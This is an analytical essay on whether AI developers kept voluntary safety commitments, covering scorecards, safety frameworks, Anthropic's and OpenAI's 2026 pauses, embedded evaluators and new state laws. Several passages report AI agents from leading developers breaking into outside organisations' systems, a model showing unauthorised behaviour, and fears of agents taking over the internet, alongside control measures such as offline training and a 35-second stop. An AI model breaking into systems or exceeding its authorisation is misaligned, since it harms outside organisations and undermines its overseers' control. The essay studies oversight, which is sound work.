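| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what models should not be used for | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk on the list | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

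Of the eight commitments, companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. Many got these points automatically because they made no audio or image models, but the eight companies that did make them still averaged 84 per cent. Protecting model weights came last with 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, which isn't possible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 67.)

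Cost explains only part of this pattern. Good security is expensive and customers rarely notice it, whereas a report on what a model can do also advertises the model. But rewards for reporting flaws are cheap for a large company, and companies averaged only 34 per cent on that commitment. Helping citizens understand AI is also cheap, and no company earned the point for it.

Visibility seems to explain more, but the method exaggerates its effect. The researchers counted only what companies had published, and companies hadn't promised to publish much. A company that kept its excellent security secret would therefore score zero for it. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for a low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because these work better when more people know about them.

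Vague wording made the scores less certain but not clearly lower. It is unclear exactly what a company must do to "advance privacy", so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some promises also didn't suit the companies that made them, since several signatories build few models of their own and have few model weights to protect.

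The scores don't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score may mean that a company promised what it was already doing.

### A deadline for safety frameworks

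At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outside testers examine their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's safety institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed memoranda that allow the US safety institute to test their models directly.

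At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made a promise with a deadline by signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that they included American, European, Middle Eastern and Asian firms. By February 2025, 20 companies had signed.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained what it would do if a model reached them. The strongest promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds. According to Tech Monitor, the companies were to publish before the next summit, in France in early 2025, but had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds. Each company could therefore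 decide what level of risk would require it to stop developing or deploying a model.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in November 2025, nine months after the summit in France, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai. This is harder to explain than the White House results, because the promise was clear, took little effort to keep and was easy for anyone to check. These companies may have faced less pressure from governments and the public to keep it.

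The 12 published safety frameworks were often too vague to hold companies accountable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, and gave them low scores. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. But they also found it difficult to predict from the texts what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

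### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they publish. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines some of these grades with the list of Seoul signatories.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
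|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F |

Two years after signing, Z.ai had still not published a framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. These two signatories averaged 0.61 overall, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had not signed, averaged 0.67. Four companies are too few to support a general conclusion, but signing in Seoul did not guarantee better conduct.

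The grades measure safety against the reviewers' own standards, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing would fail without having broken a promise. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, that several reviewers share its concerns, and that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

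The reviewers' most important finding, which doesn't depend on the grades, was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. These four companies had the best overall scores, so it is hard to blame the retreat on firms that never took safety seriously.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

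Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stricter ones for models that passed certain capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under this first policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

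Anthropic kept much of this policy while the demands were moderate. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which included new filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It had also reported small lapses in October 2024. It had finished one set of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the required margin of safety. Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.

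But Anthropic also loosened some requirements. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between its full tests from three months to six, explaining that the old schedule had led to rushed work. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to resist sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers didn't call for it.

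The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to follow the stricter measures too, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

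Anthropic said the reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) described other difficulties. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't call them safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. More powerful models came out before longer studies could finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible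 for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which had reported that the highest security standard was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

These difficulties are real, but only the argument about rivals explains why a company would keep building models that need a security standard it cannot meet alone. The company could instead promise not to build them. And if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a company can be more cautious, as Anthropic was when it activated safeguards without being sure they were necessary.

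That argument is strong if the danger depends only on the most reckless developer, as in Polborn's 2025 model, but weaker if every lab that slows down removes some danger, as in Gan's model. Anthropic didn't say how much safer or more dangerous its own pause would make the world, so readers can't tell which model is closer to its view.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described such changes as moving the goalposts, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse this one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which drops a promise to pause but doesn't commit the company to continuing. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but rivals and regulators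 can't rely on that as they could on a promise.

Anthropic replaced the promise with duties that are easier to check. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It also publishes a list of safety goals and reports whether it has met them. By April it had met two by launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report, but a company can meet goals like these without slowing down.

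### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had tied its safeguards to its rivals' conduct. In its revised Preparedness Framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, that it would announce the adjustment publicly, and that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

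Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes three promises in an appendix on competitors, which appeared in version 3.0 and was still there in version 3.4, dated 8 July. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

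| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Its full safety requirements | What it plans to do alone |
| What changes this | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals are careful |
| What follows | It may lower its requirements | It must delay if its safeguards fall short |
| If it can't tell what rivals are doing | Its requirements stay | It has no duty to delay |

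The last row matters most, because developers usually know little about each other's safeguards. If OpenAI is unsure about its rivals' safeguards, it must keep its requirements in force, whereas Anthropic in the same position does not have to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. But one careless rival is enough to let OpenAI lower its requirements. Other developers with the same clause could then cite OpenAI's lower requirements, as well as the rival's, to justify lowering their own, though OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to limit this.

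Anthropic's first two promises, to delay while it leads and to match careful rivals after that, resemble the successful slowdown by a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the second promise applies only if all the relevant rivals are careful. If ten equal developers all adopted it, each would wait for the other nine, and none would slow down. A developer with a lead would have to go first.

### Is a conditional promise more credible?

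Defenders of the change argue that nobody should rely on a company to stop while its rivals race ahead, so dropping that promise loses very little. Earlier versions of the policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. On this view, version 3.0 only made explicit that the promise had always depended on what other companies did. A smaller promise could also influence rivals more than a larger one that people doubt, provided it is believed.

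In the assurance game between companies A and B, a promise to slow down can work with less trust if it is conditional. Suppose A has promised to slow down whatever happens, but B thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that A will do it. B races, because it would slow down only if that chance were above one half. Now suppose A promises to slow down only if it sees B doing so. If B races, A races too, and B gets 1. If B slows down, it gets 4 if A keeps its word and 0 if A doesn't. B should therefore slow down if it is more than 25 per cent sure of A, so 30 per cent is now enough.

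The conditional promise has an even greater advantage in the prisoner's dilemma, where B would exploit an unconditional promise by racing if it believed A would slow down. Under the conditional promise, B gets 1 if it races and 3 if it slows down and A keeps its word, so B should slow down if it thinks the chance that A will keep its word is more than one-third.

This argument has two weaknesses when applied to Anthropic. First, the calculation assumes that A can see what B does, while Anthropic must have strong evidence. Second, the calculation has only one competitor, while Anthropic must have this evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five competitors and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five do is 33 per cent. A rival would also have to be sure of the other rivals as well as of Anthropic.

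The second weakness is that B's confidence in A depends partly on A's record, and A has just withdrawn a promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic could answer that being honest about what it can't do will make people trust its remaining promises more. That is possible, but building trust this way would take time and several kept promises, and the policy was revised four more times between April and July 2026.

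### Did the steps spread or give way?

The record supports a hopeful reading. A practice that was new in 2023 spread to 12 companies in about two years, and Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The Seoul commitments drew on these three companies' frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Some companies also copied the filters against biological weapons, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of the practice mandatory. In the threshold model, this would be a chain in which one willing developer brought in others with slightly higher thresholds.

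It is less clear that the first framework caused the others, because all the companies faced the same public worries after 2022 and the same requests from governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks anyway, perhaps a little later or in a weaker form. The practice of publishing a framework spread more than anything else, and it may change conduct as little as joining Responsible Care did.

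The other reading is that companies kept their promises until doing so required a sacrifice. The timing in 2026 fits this. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 and withdrew its promise to pause, just as that promise was becoming more likely to matter. But Anthropic says it made the change partly because thresholds are difficult to judge, so the timing also fits its own account.

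OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that AI companies did not simply retreat from their promises. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, and that it needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That is a real sacrifice in a race that depends on computing power, and OpenAI also paused some of its work.

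However, OpenAI was responding partly to a break-in by its own models, so it had reasons to act apart from its promises. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also began rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. A rewrite at that point could make the rules stricter or remove the ones that would constrain OpenAI.

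The first signs point towards stricter rules. In November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and release. Models now train without an internet connection, and the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has also called for common capability thresholds that developers could pass only after proving their safeguards are adequate, so that careful companies don't suffer commercially, according to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Like Anthropic in its industry-wide recommendations, OpenAI is seeking joint action where it no longer wants to rely on acting alone.

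I think each reading is right about some of the promises. Companies often kept promises to publish and test, and Anthropic kept a moderately expensive promise about safeguards. But the leading developers weakened their promise to stop, and keeping it would have set them back most against their rivals. The cost of the White House commitments only partly explained whether companies kept them, but none of those commitments threatened a company's place in the race.

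Better evidence would start with records of what companies did before they promised anything. King and Lenox had emissions records, but nobody has comparable records for AI companies, such as how many days each company tested a model before release or how much computing power it used for safety work. If these figures rose after a company signed, and rose less at similar companies that didn't, the promises probably helped.

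Outside reviewers could also compare what companies do in public with what they do in private. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission such reviews. If a company follows its framework even where outsiders can't see, that supports the hopeful reading. Anthropic's yearly review will cover only procedures, so it could confirm that a risk report came out on time without judging whether the model was safe enough to build.

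The clauses about rivals offer a more direct test. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that it can adopt at similar or lower cost. OpenAI's offline training and 35-second stop may qualify. If Anthropic matches them, or publicly explains why they don't qualify, the clause is having some effect. If neither company ever mentions a rival's safeguards when it changes its own, the clauses are probably not influencing either company.

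## Companies that slowed down alone, and what their rivals did

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own work at least five times, although no law or agreement forced them to. These months are a good place to look for evidence that restraint can spread from one developer to the next, as it does in the threshold model.

A rival can match a company's slowdown by announcing that it agrees or by giving up some time or secrecy of its own. Giving these up counts for more if outsiders can verify it, because almost everything the public knows about the five slowdowns comes from the companies themselves.

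### Five slowdowns in four months

As background, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts a series of incidents in which AI agents from several leading developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems, often during tests.

| Disclosed | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
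| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it trusted new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First training stage of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused some of its model training in August and introduced new security controls, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared models for release, while other training could continue. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run of this kind until 28 August.

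Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had stopped some training of unreleased models after two incidents that came to light in late July. Anthropic announced the pause 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, but the timing suggests that the pause was not a response to OpenAI. If it had already lasted three weeks by 31 August, it began by 10 August, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

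Both companies announced their August pauses only afterward, so rivals couldn't respond to them at the time. The pauses therefore couldn't work like the leader's slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although they may have changed what each company expected of the other later.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September after further incidents, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause did not cover its less capable models or any work without tools. By November, OpenAI was describing how its models train without an internet connection, so at least some training had presumably resumed.

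OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. A company that shelves a release loses sales, but can still use the model internally to build the next one. A rival that sees only public releases could mistake a shelved release for slower research.

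### Agreement in nine hours

The most visible exchange between the companies began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower growth in AI capabilities. He argued that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build AI. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models, but with enough time to make them safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it.

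Amodei proposed three steps. Two required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the other step, giving a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic would give up some secrecy but would slow down very little.

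*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of rivals' replies to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later, Elon Musk, who runs the developer formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

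These statements used similar words but committed the speakers to different things. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would delay releases without slowing the race. A separate Outlook India analysis, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, found that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan.

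Altman did accept one part of it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He added that his company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

The essay may have had little influence on Altman's general support for pacing. He said that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks, and the day before the essay came out, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But his pledge on evaluators is the clearest case in 2026 of one AI company responding to another's voluntary step, because he adopted a rival's proposal within three hours and credited the rival.

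### What the two companies gave their evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. A Reuters report on the website of the Singapore broadcaster CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, describes the terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

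The visits vary in length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month visit by a team of six, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announced a six-week pilot. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Each assessor sees material chosen for its task |
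| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal messages, and conversations mainly with approved staff |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risk, but narrow redactions | Apollo accepts redactions of confidential evidence |
| If the company withholds something | METR can publicly question the redaction | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |

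Anthropic's terms are broader, but they apply in full only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in that tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them.

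OpenAI's version drew more criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that it existed and thought the assessors were well chosen, but he concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-like access. METR can set its own priorities only within one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which seemed to Mowshowitz a lot like contract work.

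The limits on conversations may matter most, because employees can point outsiders to problems they didn't know to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

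OpenAI therefore matched all of Anthropic's pledge on 12 September and part of its action two months later. By then it had other reasons to act. California had just sued the company over its agents' conduct, and OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

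### What outsiders have verified so far

METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of this speedup came from the help of AI itself. The Associated Press reported this in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI.

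A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know whether another company really had. METR confirmed that Anthropic had become faster, but nobody outside the company has published a comparable measurement of a slowdown. The estimate compares one year with the next, so it can't show what the August pause did. Six METR employees inside the company are probably well placed to confirm whether the delay of 30 November is real.

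OpenAI's assessors will examine whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they didn't. Their reports could be very useful for safety but still leave Anthropic unsure how fast OpenAI is advancing. OpenAI has separately begun to release data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so the figures are hard to compare, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

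Evaluators also need time. After the summer's best-known break-in, at the AI company Hugging Face, two METR employees and a third researcher investigated OpenAI but had only six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A team that stays for months can do better if it is large enough for the amount of material.

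### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. The announcement was unusual because no incident had forced it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive wrote about the most dangerous stretch of AI development and said developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

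In the meantime, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to work such as safety and monitoring, following dozens of engineers who had already moved from improving capabilities, according to UA.News. The company also said it would not use any new model for research on better capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Smaller-scale research continued throughout, which Amodei admitted would make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

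He considered six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. The delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models.

The six-week delay looks smaller next to the speed METR measured. A company working twice as fast as last year would still make about 1.8 times last year's progress if it stopped for six weeks. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. It would take almost nine such delays to gain one year, and they would use up even a 12-month lead over China if Chinese developers kept going.

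The decision does answer one criticism of his September essay. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call for restraint came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that binds everyone can benefit the leading company by preserving its lead. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their appeal was otherwise a bid to capture the regulators. A delay that only Anthropic accepts reduces its lead, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the essay was.

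A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass humans. UA.News's 3 December comparison of the two companies mentioned no matching delay by OpenAI.

Three days is too short a time to conclude that OpenAI has refused to follow Anthropic in slowing down. Starting or postponing a large training run takes planning, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a cooperative rival catches up before it slows down. OpenAI's behaviour in December may therefore look the same whether the company plans to follow Anthropic or overtake it.

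An earlier delay by Anthropic offers little encouragement. Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the public could use Claude, and competition intensified. But Anthropic was then a small company whose restraint few people had reason to notice, which is no longer true.

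### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Amodei argues that rivals might copy a careful company even if they don't share its concerns, a process he calls the "race to the top". In his account, a company adopts a responsible practice, and some recruits or customers choose the company for that reason. Its competitors notice they are losing people or sales and adopt the practice too. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

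To illustrate what the theory requires with invented numbers, suppose a safety practice costs a company 5 a year, and a company without it loses 8 worth of recruits to a rival that has it.

| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | −5, −5 | 3, −8 |
| **A does not** | −8, 3 | 0, 0 |

Companies A and B each gain 3 by adopting the practice, whatever the other does, so both adopt it, even though each would save 5 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the public, because the temptation to get ahead now leads to more caution. One company can start the process alone, without trust or enforcement.

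If the practice costs 20 instead of 5, however, neither company adopts it, because A would rather lose recruits worth 8. The mechanism works only while a practice costs less than the people and customers it attracts are worth. This may be why safety frameworks spread among developers while the leading developers withdrew their promises to pause. A long slowdown probably costs more than any recruits it could win are worth. Companies would accept higher costs if more of the best researchers refused to work anywhere careless.

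Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many told him they had joined because of some responsible practice. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did. He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media.

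Amodei's testimony is first-hand, but he has an interest in the conclusion. He names no company or practice in it and gives no count of successes and failures. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice that hadn't influenced them. Anthropic's rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care.

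Altman's pledge on evaluators fits the idea that companies compete over safety, but recruitment can't explain it. No candidate could have rejected OpenAI over embedded evaluators in the two and a half hours before he agreed to them. He more likely acted out of concern for OpenAI's reputation, and a quick promise may improve a company's reputation more than fulfilling that promise does.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's race to the top also speeds up the race to build powerful AI. Amodei says a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but concedes that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. Anthropic is therefore encouraging others both to be more careful and to build powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, thinks this is a bad trade. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, where Amodei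 himself says a company can still influence its rivals to some extent.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but not always. Their dispute depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling to second place and how much slower its rivals would then move, neither of which anyone has measured. METR's finding makes the second question more pressing, because Anthropic's contribution to the race may now be growing much faster than before.

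### Did anyone slow down because a rival had?

None of the slowdowns in 2026 was clearly a response to a rival's. OpenAI slowed down three times, each time after problems with its own models. Anthropic's August pause followed its own incidents and probably began before OpenAI disclosed anything. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, Amodei attributed it to a higher standard of safety, not to anything OpenAI had done. The only clear case of one company copying another involved evaluators, who make a company more open but do not slow it down.

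Rivals may still have had some influence. Anthropic's managers may have found it easier to delay a model in November because OpenAI had just shelved one. But the two companies also faced many of the same pressures, so they could have changed course at the same time without reacting to each other. The most obvious shared pressure was the incidents, and Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the worst of them had happened to it.

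Employees also pressed both companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) noted the criticism that signers of the July statement on pacing were asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. Shortly before Amodei's first essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He had previously worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Staff pressure makes the race to the top harder to test, because a company that appears to be copying a competitor's practice may have adopted it to satisfy its own employees.

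There was also political pressure. Berkowitz observed that the September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were looking for ways to restrain the industry, and that public caution might be the companies' only way to avoid harsher rules. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto added that two American companies were so far ahead that they seemed able to slow down without losing their lead. If he is right, the September agreement is weak evidence of how they would act with a third competitor close behind.

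Anthropic's share sale makes its motives even harder to judge. The company went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest amount on record. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have thought a safer company was worth a six-week delay, or they may have been reacting to other news. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which, but it does suggest that the delay hurt Anthropic less than a simple model of the race would imply. OpenAI responded to the same conflict by putting off its own listing.

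Continuing research during a pause also makes it harder to measure how much a company has slowed down. Suppose a company announces a six-week delay to a training run and uses the time for small experiments that improve the run enough to save four weeks. Its next model arrives only two weeks late. A rival that wanted to match the real slowdown would have to know how much time the experiments saved, and it could learn this only from the company itself or from evaluators with access to the research.

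## Attempts to bind every developer by law or agreement

A company that can't tell how much its rival has slowed down may prefer a rule that both have to obey. By late 2026, several legislatures had turned parts of the companies' voluntary practice into law. But none of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, and in early December proposals for such limits were still only essays, outlines and bills.

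### From company frameworks to statutes

The first American laws focused on transparency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. He hoped disclosure would produce evidence for better rules later. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

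California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, which the leading companies already did. It added requirements to follow the published framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's law follows California's closely but shortens the deadline to 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. Illinois passed its own disclosure law in 2026.

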